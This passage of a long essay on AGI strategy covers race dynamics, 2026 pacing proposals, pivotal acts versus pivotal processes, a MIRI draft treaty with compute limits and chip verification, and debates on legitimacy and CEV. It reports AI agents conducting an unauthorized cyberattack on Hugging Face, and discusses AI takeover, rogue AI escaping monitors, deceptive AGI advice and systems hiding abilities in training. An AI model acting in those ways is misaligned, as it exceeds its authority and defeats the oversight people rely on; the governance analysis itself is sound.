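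Altman also wrote, in a passage Euronews quotes, that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". His remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. His concern is similar to Hanson's worry about the effects of expecting one winner, but his remedy doesn't address the danger that one of the many people with the technology might use it to build something catastrophic.

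### The national race

The argument for being first soon extended to states. In comments that Hanson quoted in "Total Tech Wars", Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would let a private company keep a decisive lead in uploading. He thought a state in the lead could use a loyal population of uploads to disarm the world's dictatorships and solve collective action problems. He also argued that if uploads were controllable enough for humans to stay rich as their owners, someone could use them to create a singleton.

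Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much longer case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development within a few years, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, partly for safety, since a lead of two years rather than two months would let it slow down at a dangerous stage. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

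AI companies have made related arguments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He wanted to restrict chip exports to China, which would lengthen the democracies' lead by slowing China rather than by speeding them up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed about export controls but thought treating China so openly as an adversary was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Mowshowitz also read the essay as committing to race because others would go ahead regardless.

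The original argument compared how likely different projects were to lose control of their systems, but supporters of a national race often care at least as much about which government will control a system that works. The more careful project may not belong to the government they prefer, since a democracy might build AGI recklessly while a dictatorship builds it with great care. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a government that regards a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction has a high enmity. With a lead of 0.2, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

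### What the winner would do with a lead

In 2024, the writer Gwern Branwen asked what the United States would do with a victory in the race to AGI. He imagined that the United States got AGI and showed it to the world, and that China responded with an emergency programme that succeeded a year later. During that year, the United States could attack Chinese AI projects with a huge hacking campaign, seek approval for air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy rapid economic growth. He thought that people who couldn't say which of these they wanted had no good reason to race.

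Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't solve this if the government was unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. Branwen compared this to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Destroying Moscow might have preserved the monopoly, but the United States was not going to do it, and the Soviet Union got its own bomb.

This objection is very strong against people who want to win but have no plan for the period afterwards. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who wanted an aligned AGI first in order to carry out a pivotal act. A government could use the year to make its own system safer, but that wouldn't stop China from finishing an unsafe one. So a national race for the sake of safety seems to need either a pivotal act or an agreement with the loser, and its supporters have often described neither in much detail.

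A rival might also try to stop the leader before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would see another country's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to their own survival, and would sabotage it. They could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compared it to nuclear deterrence. They thought an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and might provoke attacks that would stop it.

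Sabotage, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model, would reduce the value of a lead. If the second team can set the leader back by 0.3, a lead of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, and with enmity of 0.5 the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting the race. But deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing and to judge correctly when the other has gone too far, so Drexler's doubts about inspection apply here too.

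Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a broader case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argued that racing isn't even in a country's self-interest, because it makes catastrophes, including nuclear ones, more likely and leaves less time for safety research. They also doubted that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and thought cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

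The argument against racing is strongest if takeoff is slow. A country that races to a six-month lead in a ten-year takeoff has taken large risks for a temporary advantage. If takeoff lasts a week, winning may be worth as much as supporters of racing believe, although a disaster would be much harder to stop. The argument also requires that cooperation be possible. A government that would prefer an agreement may still race if it expects the other side to cheat, and Hanson thought this kind of expectation could be self-fulfilling.

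### Pacing in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were talking openly about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still held that if people like him didn't build AI, they would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But he also thought that building it too fast was reckless, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

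Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. The first was that AI systems were getting better at developing AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The second was that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and seeking cooperation with authoritarian states where possible.

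OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the idea of an agreed pace. It suggested that governments might set up a joint project for the leading developers to join, or that everyone might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. A joint project would reduce the number of teams, while a limit on growth would leave them separate but make it harder for any of them to gain by cutting corners.

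Altman supported pacing AI development but distinguished this from stopping it. In comments reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that competitive pressure on American companies could not justify recklessness, and that no single country or laboratory should gain outsized power. OpenAI had begun writing an explicit argument for the safety of major training runs before starting them. He thought companies could take such steps without waiting for new laws, but would need government help with international coordination.

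In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when the leading American companies were often only a few months apart. This is a small example of using a lead for safety. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but only about a seventeenth of the two years Yudkowsky wanted.

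Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warned against confusing this with a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. A company can set an example from second place, so wanting others to copy its safety practices is not a reason to be first. He thought Anthropic was running both races and encouraging others to do the same. Wei Dai had a similar complaint about MIRI's early plan, which he said had inspired new competitors.

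Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI development depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice. That is a good reason to be careful, but it supports being first only if the developer stays careful under pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, went further in one respect by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it also described competition as a protection against concentrated power, and acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

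National rivalry limits how far companies can slow down alone. Amodei estimated that Chinese models were generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-month pause by all the American companies might use up that whole lead, so a longer one would probably need China's agreement. Neither government seemed eager. According to Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

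## Ending the danger without one decisive project

The pacing proposals of 2026 would slow the race but leave open how the danger ends. MIRI reasoned in 2017 that one careful project would end it by using an aligned AGI to stop everyone else. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano rejected that step in 2022, although they agreed that later projects would still be dangerous. Critch wanted many institutions to share the job, while Christiano expected many AI systems to reduce the risk gradually. MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt dangerous AI development instead.

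### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, took apart an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the other projects.

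Critch accepted the first two claims, except that he would have written that the world, not the first group, allows other projects to continue. If stopping them is the world's job, the first group can help without doing it alone. He also expected a company to develop some surprising capabilities well before AGI, and thought it could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. A company might let government engineers watch its system break into a copy of their own network. Those engineers could then help to bring in regulation, so that nobody would have to use a super-powerful AI to stop other projects at the last minute.

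His other objection was to what the plan does to a project years before anyone could carry it out. The methods he had in mind included hacking into rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running AI-written media campaigns to get them shut down, and threatening to do such things. Only people who can tolerate a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world would join such a project. Critch expected several consequences:

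- Other organizations stop trusting the project and don't want to work with it.
- Staff stop trusting one another. As the team grows, a new employee with ordinary opinions may look like someone who will betray the plan.
- If the project does get a powerful technology, its staff feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.
- Employees leave and take knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks.

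In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that fear would count as higher enmity, which makes the winner less careful. Critch later added that a chief executive should be nervous about such employees too, because someone willing to attack other companies for the greater good might also walk out with the company's AGI on a thumb drive.

This is a plausible account of how organizations behave, but Critch gave no examples of a project going wrong in this way. He was reassured that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse pivotal acts. That is fairly weak evidence about their intentions, since a company planning one would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

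Critch thought humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies like an AGI that has escaped onto the internet. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build them themselves. An AGI that recommends an attack on other people's property might be deceiving its operators, and they might not be able to tell.

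One reader replied that Critch's opponents were much more pessimistic about persuading governments, rather than committing a fallacy. The reader added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who cannot convince the United Nations. Another reader questioned the second claim, which Critch had accepted, arguing that a safe leading project might protect people without stopping anyone, by supplying vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. This reader later acknowledged that safety work might slow the leader so much that less careful projects overtook it.

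### A process instead of an act

Critch described his alternative two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He still thought humanity needed to change course, but he wanted several institutions to bring about the change together. He called this a pivotal process.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it all on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and several states installed them in their own territory. Critch didn't claim that this system would be enough, but asked readers to assume it would be for the sake of argument.

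Critch thought a process would be safer than a single pivotal act because it can happen in pieces, without changing the whole world at once. He also thought it would be more practical because it would alarm other laboratories and militaries less and would not require staff willing to break into rivals' computers. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, but took this as a reason not to give one institution the whole job.

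Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left out the details. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what would happen to countries that refused, whether the plan included killing their leaders with drones, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. He granted that Critch's proposal might turn out to be less scary, but said nobody could judge that until Critch made it less vague.

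Other participants tried to work out how the monitoring could function. One of them listed four possibilities:

- The detectors are imprecise and quick to act, so they shut down computers everywhere.
- The detectors are imprecise and slow to act, so a rogue AI can probably escape notice.
- The detectors are precise but never change, so their makers had to get a very difficult task right without testing them on later kinds of AI.
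- The detectors are precise because their makers keep updating them, which gives a rogue AI the chance to corrupt the updates.

A participant who had spent a career on hardware and software systems thought the danger of hacking was exaggerated. The computers that inspect internet traffic could be limited to sending one simple kind of alarm to a central machine, and a person could review each alarm before anyone acted on it. But the participant also saw that the system could fail without being hacked, by not recognizing a rogue AI. False alarms would also be a problem. If the network checked a billion computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, people would have to review a thousand false alarms every day. Firing an emitter by mistake at a computer in another country might look much like a missile strike.

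### Bensinger's defence of keeping both options

Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that "melt all GPUs" was probably a needlessly dangerous example, and he welcomed a search for better ones. If that search found that a process was most likely to work, he would support it. But he didn't want people to rule out acts in advance. He worried that involving many actors would hide a plan's flaws and might lead to "design by committee".

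Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but someone else may still cause one because nobody stopped them. He compared this to the early months of COVID-19, when the American drug regulator blocked many tests. That prevented any harm the tests might have caused, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He expected careful AGI projects to already be slower than careless ones, so extra steps could leave them with too little time.

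Much depends on whether institutions can make up for one another's failures. Suppose ten institutions each have an independent 90% chance of doing their part. A plan that needs all ten has about a 35% chance of working, while a plan that needs any seven has about a 99% chance. Bensinger seems to have been imagining something closer to the first case, and Critch the second. Critch's immune system probably contains both, since several companies could make the emitters, but one large country without any would leave a gap that other countries couldn't fill from their own territory.

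Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. One of his opponents gave roughly the same figure for acts planned as pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that each side publicly treat the other's preferred option as worth serious study. That would preserve both options, but it doesn't fully answer Critch, who thought that intending a pivotal act is itself harmful. Hiring a team to prepare for a pivotal act does harm, though discussing such acts in an academic paper may not.

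Another commenter thought the intention would hardly matter by the time anyone had an aligned AGI, because its operators would ask it whether to act alone or with others, and it would correct them if they had chosen badly. This assumes the AGI is trustworthy enough to settle the question. It also leaves out the years before AGI exists, when fear of the plan could make the race worse. One reply pointed out that a pivotal process might already be complete by the time an aligned AGI exists, so that nobody builds an autonomous AGI until people have solved alignment.

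### Christiano's gradual alternative

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup, and that dangerous systems might arrive soon, without any warning that everyone recognized. He expected that once AI had a large effect on the world, a complete transformation would take years rather than decades, and possibly only months. He also had limited faith in governments. In 2019 he had thought the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge were about even, but the response to COVID-19 made him more pessimistic.

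He parted from Yudkowsky over whether any single action has to end the danger. In his view, aligned AI systems can reduce the risk from unaligned ones in at least three ways:

- They can speed up alignment research, so that later systems are safer.
- They can produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, which might persuade governments and companies to be more careful.
- They can use up what Christiano called "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

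Yudkowsky's imagined AI pulls ahead partly because it enters a world where nobody else can do what it does. Christiano expected slightly weaker AI systems to have changed that world first. If an unaligned AI planned to get rich by trading shares, for instance, other AI systems would already have taken the easy profits. If it planned to steal computing power, they would already have repaired most of the weak security.

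Christiano expected this because developers train AI systems to do impressive things. A system that hides its abilities to cause trouble later will tend to score worse in training than one that shows them, so training should select against it. He thought people would certainly have seen AI systems do slightly less impressive things before one could design advanced nanotechnology. He also thought that AI systems that can double the speed of AI research should be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He accepted that this doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the AIs might fail at alignment too, and capabilities would be advancing at the same time.

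Yudkowsky had argued that people could not safely rely on an AI's alignment research because they could not check it. Christiano thought that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is true of a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It is less clear for a new theory of how to control superintelligence, since experts can miss a false assumption for years, as in Wei Dai's example of cryptography.

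Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had misjudged the politics of pivotal acts. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to take away everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He expected them to respond strongly, and thought a developer would find it much harder to take over the world in secret than Yudkowsky supposed. Strict international limits on computing would be an unusual political success, but Christiano gave them much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival. In his view, Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about government to prefer the pivotal act so confidently.

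Christiano said he had stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them. He also withdrew one claim from the original post, that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a LessWrong post, traced the dispute to the speed of takeoff, how far researchers can align systems built by roughly current methods, and what kinds of argument each man was willing to accept.

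In a separate exchange, Bensinger made what may be the most serious objection, that aligned systems as capable as unaligned ones won't protect people if attacking is much easier than defending. Christiano expected that imbalance to worsen gradually, as it does with terrorism. Governments could improve defences and restrict particular weapons, and might eventually need stronger agreements or even a world government. He thought that society, with AI's help, would by then be better able to handle this, because it would have done the equivalent of decades or centuries of thinking in a few years.

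### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI kept the goal of ending the acute risk period when it changed its strategy in 2023, but it no longer expected anyone to align an AGI in time to do it. Soares had written in December 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some staff more than expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

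The public and politicians responded better than MIRI had expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a United States Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

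MIRI still thought that its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked even worse. In a dissent published with the announcement, one staff member predicted that influencing AI laboratories would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

The new strategy also changed what people would do with the time gained. Yudkowsky and Soares now thought that humanity should not attempt to align superintelligence at humanity's present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading people, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Soares also thought this would be easier for regulators, who might struggle to tell when ordinary AI research had become safe. Wei Dai had recommended a similar approach as an alternative to the institute's original plan,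 and a halt would provide the long delay that his proposal needs.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three other paths. Barnett and Scher wrote it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose views are not necessarily those of MIRI as a whole. The table gives the paper's ratings of four dangers.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad permanent outcome, such as a lasting dictatorship |
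|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: states hold back AI by threatening one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

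Barnett and Scher distinguished the off switch from the halt because governments might agree to build an off switch before they agreed to a halt. An off switch consists of the laws, institutions and technical equipment that would let countries stop AI development together. Officials who doubt that AI will escape human control might still want one in case terrorists or a hostile state misused AI.

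The ratings in the first row apply to a halt that governments have managed to set up and enforce. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of doing so separately, as a drawback. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a halt and 5% with one, but a campaign for a halt has only a 10% chance of success. If a failed campaign doesn't make matters worse, the campaign lowers the overall risk from 50% to 45.5%. That is still a very large benefit, but the remaining risk is far higher than the low risk in the table.

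### What a halt would have to verify

In 2015, Dewey listed international coordination as one of his four strategies but gave few details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same MIRI team, supplied many of those details in a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions.

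A halt to AI development has to include both leading countries, the United States and China, and the rest of the world has to follow. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would limit the total number of calculations that developers use to train a model:

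- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

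To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spying, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inside those sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. They would need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant equipment that could do some of the checking.

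A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. If each H100 sustains 500 trillion operations a second, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. A secret site with 1,600 could do it in two weeks. It would have cost about $50 million, which a company or a small state could afford, so the coalition can't search only giant data centres.

Better algorithms would weaken any limit on chips, including these. Scher and colleagues therefore wanted to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If the ban slowed efficiency gains from a tripling every year to 10% a year, efficiency would improve less than sevenfold in twenty years, compared with about 240-fold in five years without the ban.

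The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because a few people can do research without the heavy electricity use that makes a data centre detectable. The treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find them. The limits on training and research support each other, because researchers without many chips can't easily test whether their ideas work on a large scale. Some useful research would probably still escape notice, and the limits on training might have to be tightened as a result.

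Scher and colleagues thought the halt might have to last for decades. They believed their proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but that new ways of building AI could undermine it. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it. The treaty would mean forgoing some benefits of AI, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and creating some new opportunities for authoritarian rule. They judged these drawbacks smaller than the danger of continuing to race.

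### What stops the last unwilling project

Suppose nearly every country has joined one of these efforts, but one government refuses. It has 1,600 hidden chips, its researchers see no danger, and it intends to build a superintelligence.

Critch's process would begin with attempts to persuade a country that refused to install the pulse emitters, through demonstrations of the danger and pressure from other states. If that failed, the emitters would have to work there without the country's consent, so somebody would have to attack its territory, as in Yudkowsky's example. This use of force would still differ from Yudkowsky's example in important ways, because governments would decide on it together, AGI developers would not control the weapons, and people would have had years to discuss when to use them.

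Christiano's approach may not need to stop the project. If the rest of the world has 99% of the resources and equally good aligned AI, it can put 99 times as many resources into defence as the project puts into attack. But if defending against an engineered disease takes 500 times the resources needed to make it, the larger side still loses. It also loses if the project can grow much faster than everyone else. If the project's resources doubled every week while the rest of the world hardly grew, the project would match the rest of the world in about seven weeks. Christiano would presumably expect governments to notice and intervene before then, but his approach would then also depend on force or an effective law.

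MIRI's treaty is the most explicit about how a coalition would respond to an AI project in a country outside it. The coalition would refuse to sell the country chips or chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt the project if necessary. These measures could work well against a small country that depends on foreign suppliers. They would be much more dangerous against a nuclear power, which was Yudkowsky's worry about such agreements in 2021. Having both the United States and China in the coalition reduces that problem, but other nuclear powers would still have to join or be deterred.

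The most dangerous project that refuses to stop might also belong to a treaty member that changes its mind. A large country that left would already have most of its chips in working data centres, and it could start training as soon as it expelled the inspectors. With a million H100s, it would reach 10^24 operations in about half an hour. A model trained at that scale would not necessarily be dangerous, but in a month the same chips could perform over a thousand times as many operations. The other members would know exactly where the chips were and could threaten to destroy them, but they would have very little time to decide.

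## Who may act for everyone: early answers on legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. A coalition that threatened another country's chips would at least be enforcing a treaty its members had signed, but a single project that disabled everyone else's machines, or launched an AI to shape the whole future, would have no such agreement. It is hard to see how a few dozen researchers would get the right to do either.

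The usual defence of acting without consent is necessity, as when a passer-by breaks down the door of a burning house without asking the owner. The analogy is weaker for an AI project, because the people affected could be asked, many of them don't believe they are in danger, and the project might itself kill everyone. Suppose its plan would lower the risk of extinction from 50% to 10%. That would be a large improvement, but the project would still expose eight billion people to a one-in-ten chance of dying through its own mistakes, having asked almost none of them. If it had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could take it to court afterwards, as the owner of the house could with the passer-by.

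The problem contains three questions that are easy to run together:

- Whose values does the result serve?
- Who authorised the project to act?
- Who can correct the result afterwards?

A kind king may serve his subjects' interests even though they never chose him and can't remove him. An elected government has the voters' authority and must stand for re-election, but it may still treat a minority badly.

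### Hibbard's case for democratic control

A year before Yudkowsky published coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, challenged the Singularity Institute on who would choose an AI's goals. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that companies and governments would choose the goals of the most powerful systems, rather than researchers, because they would own the five-billion-dollar computers that ran them. He expected these owners to choose profit or political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them protect everyone else, and he wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules. In a later message, he added that the people who train young AIs should face public monitoring and the kind of screening that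 governments use for people who control major weapons.

Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable. He had also argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendly AI well. Hibbard thought, based on history, that it was dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day that "there is nothing to fight over". In his view, it would be no fairer for one civilization to impose its morality on the next billion years than for one person to. A Friendly AI would have to be able to improve morally, and its makers would have to start it from something that represented the whole species. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it a representative set. He found it hard to believe that anyone with that much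 understanding would use it for something "small and mean". People without that understanding would destroy the world and themselves, whatever they were trying to achieve.

This argument works only if people with the technical skill also tend to be fair, and Yudkowsky gave little reason to think they do. Someone could know how to build a representative AI and not want to. The people with the skill may also not be in charge. Hibbard expected wealthy organizations to get the important discoveries by reading about them, hiring the researchers, buying the work or, in the case of governments, seizing it.

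Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, which he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed to do. Hibbard drafted a rule under which an AI's basic values would be human happiness, which it would learn to recognize in faces, voices and body language with the help of experts on human behaviour. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI could satisfy these values with a euphoric drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins, and would seem to work well until it was strong enough to do so. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent system would connect happiness with family life, health, freedom and friends. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

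Yudkowsky thought the draft showed what was wrong with leaving the matter to politics. "There is no divine right of democracy", he wrote, and he called Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky was right that a majority can authorise a design that kills everyone, so authority isn't enough for safety. But spotting the mistake doesn't give anyone authority over everyone else. A surgeon who knows far more than a patient still needs the patient's consent. A legislature could leave the technical rules to experts and forbid any launch until several independent groups of them had approved the design.

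According to Hibbard, Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the mailing list, thought the main disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a sudden rise to very high levels of intelligence. He expected the public to notice and get frightened, and politicians to act. He saw three policies: ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was impossible to enforce, and put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 100%. He answered the worry that rules would slow only the projects that obeyed them by arguing that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could spend as much on safe AI as it once had on the atomic bomb.

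A week-long takeoff would leave no time for a vote once it started, but that doesn't explain why nobody could ask for consent during the years the Singularity Institute expected to work on the problem beforehand. The better explanation is that Yudkowsky expected the answer to be either no or a harmful set of conditions.

### Whose values CEV would serve

Yudkowsky based CEV on the considered wishes of all humanity partly so that its programmers would not impose their own values. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

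Yudkowsky argued for this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless because they would ignore the advice, just as an atheist programmer would ignore their advice to implement the Qur'an. But each side could usefully advise the other to distrust its present opinions, ask what wiser versions of people would think, and include everyone. He said he then followed the advice he would have given the terrorists.

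This is a good test for favouritism, but it doesn't create an obligation. Someone might sincerely want a rival's AI to include the whole world and still want his own to serve only his friends. Yudkowsky seems to have understood this. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he said that having everyone's considered judgements carried out was his attempt to be fair, not a personal taste like a liking for cookies.

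CEV can also be unfair to minorities. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20% of people cared about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone do anything with his own computing power, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. They might also vote to leave the 20% out of future decisions. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility and refused to program in a bill of rights to prevent it. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway.

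Most constitutional democracies put some rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority because majorities can be cruel. Yudkowsky chose not to, because a mistaken right could last forever. Both approaches rest on respectable ideas of fairness, but the programmers would have chosen between them for everyone. He also gave a vote only to people now alive. Chimpanzees would get one if those people's extrapolated wishes favoured it, and future generations would depend on the same people's concern for them.

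### Authority and correction under CEV

Yudkowsky acknowledged that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision, and that the programmers would be making it. Samantha Atkins, a participant in the discussion, objected that the AI would be an outside solution instead of humanity solving its own problems. He told her to assign moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors, who he said were human too and intended to fix things. It was honourable to take responsibility, but doing so did not give them permission to act.

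Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the authority to act for everyone would have to come from what people would say under better conditions. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient, and Yudkowsky described CEV's likely role as "emergency first aid". But a doctor has to ask a patient who is awake, and may not overrule a refusal because the patient would agree after ten more years of study.

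Yudkowsky accepted this rule between humans. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, he wrote, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real wishes. People are bad at predicting what others would want, and too eager to interfere in their lives for their own good. He thought an AI could be different on both counts. But someone would have to check that it was before turning it on, and under his plan that would mostly have been the programmers.

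He did plan some ways to stop a CEV. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", an unusually tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could also call off the launch themselves, but they could not adjust a running CEV to get a result they liked better. If the outcome was terrible, he would allow about three attempts with different definitions of what humanity wants, because anyone who searched through sixteen would in effect be picking a favourite.

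He was unsure whether it was safe to let a judge give even a yes-or-no verdict. Americans from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone, but most abolitionists among them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. They might have rejected a future better than their own time. A judge chosen today could make the same kind of mistake.

After the launch, people would depend on the AI to correct itself. It was supposed to change the rules if people objected, or if it could predict that they would object later. Eventually, as people became wise enough, their direct votes would take over. All of this depends on the AI's model of what people want. If the AI wrongly concludes that people are content with a change, it has no reason to reverse it, and it may discount their complaints as a mistake they will outgrow.

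Hanson accused Yudkowsky in December 2008 of wanting to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that if someone expects a very fast takeoff and can choose an AI's goals, it takes some work to find a way *not* to take over. He regarded CEV as that work. Hanson said he had not meant to object to the plan and approved of someone working on it, but he worried that people would overestimate the chance of such a takeoff and neglect other futures.

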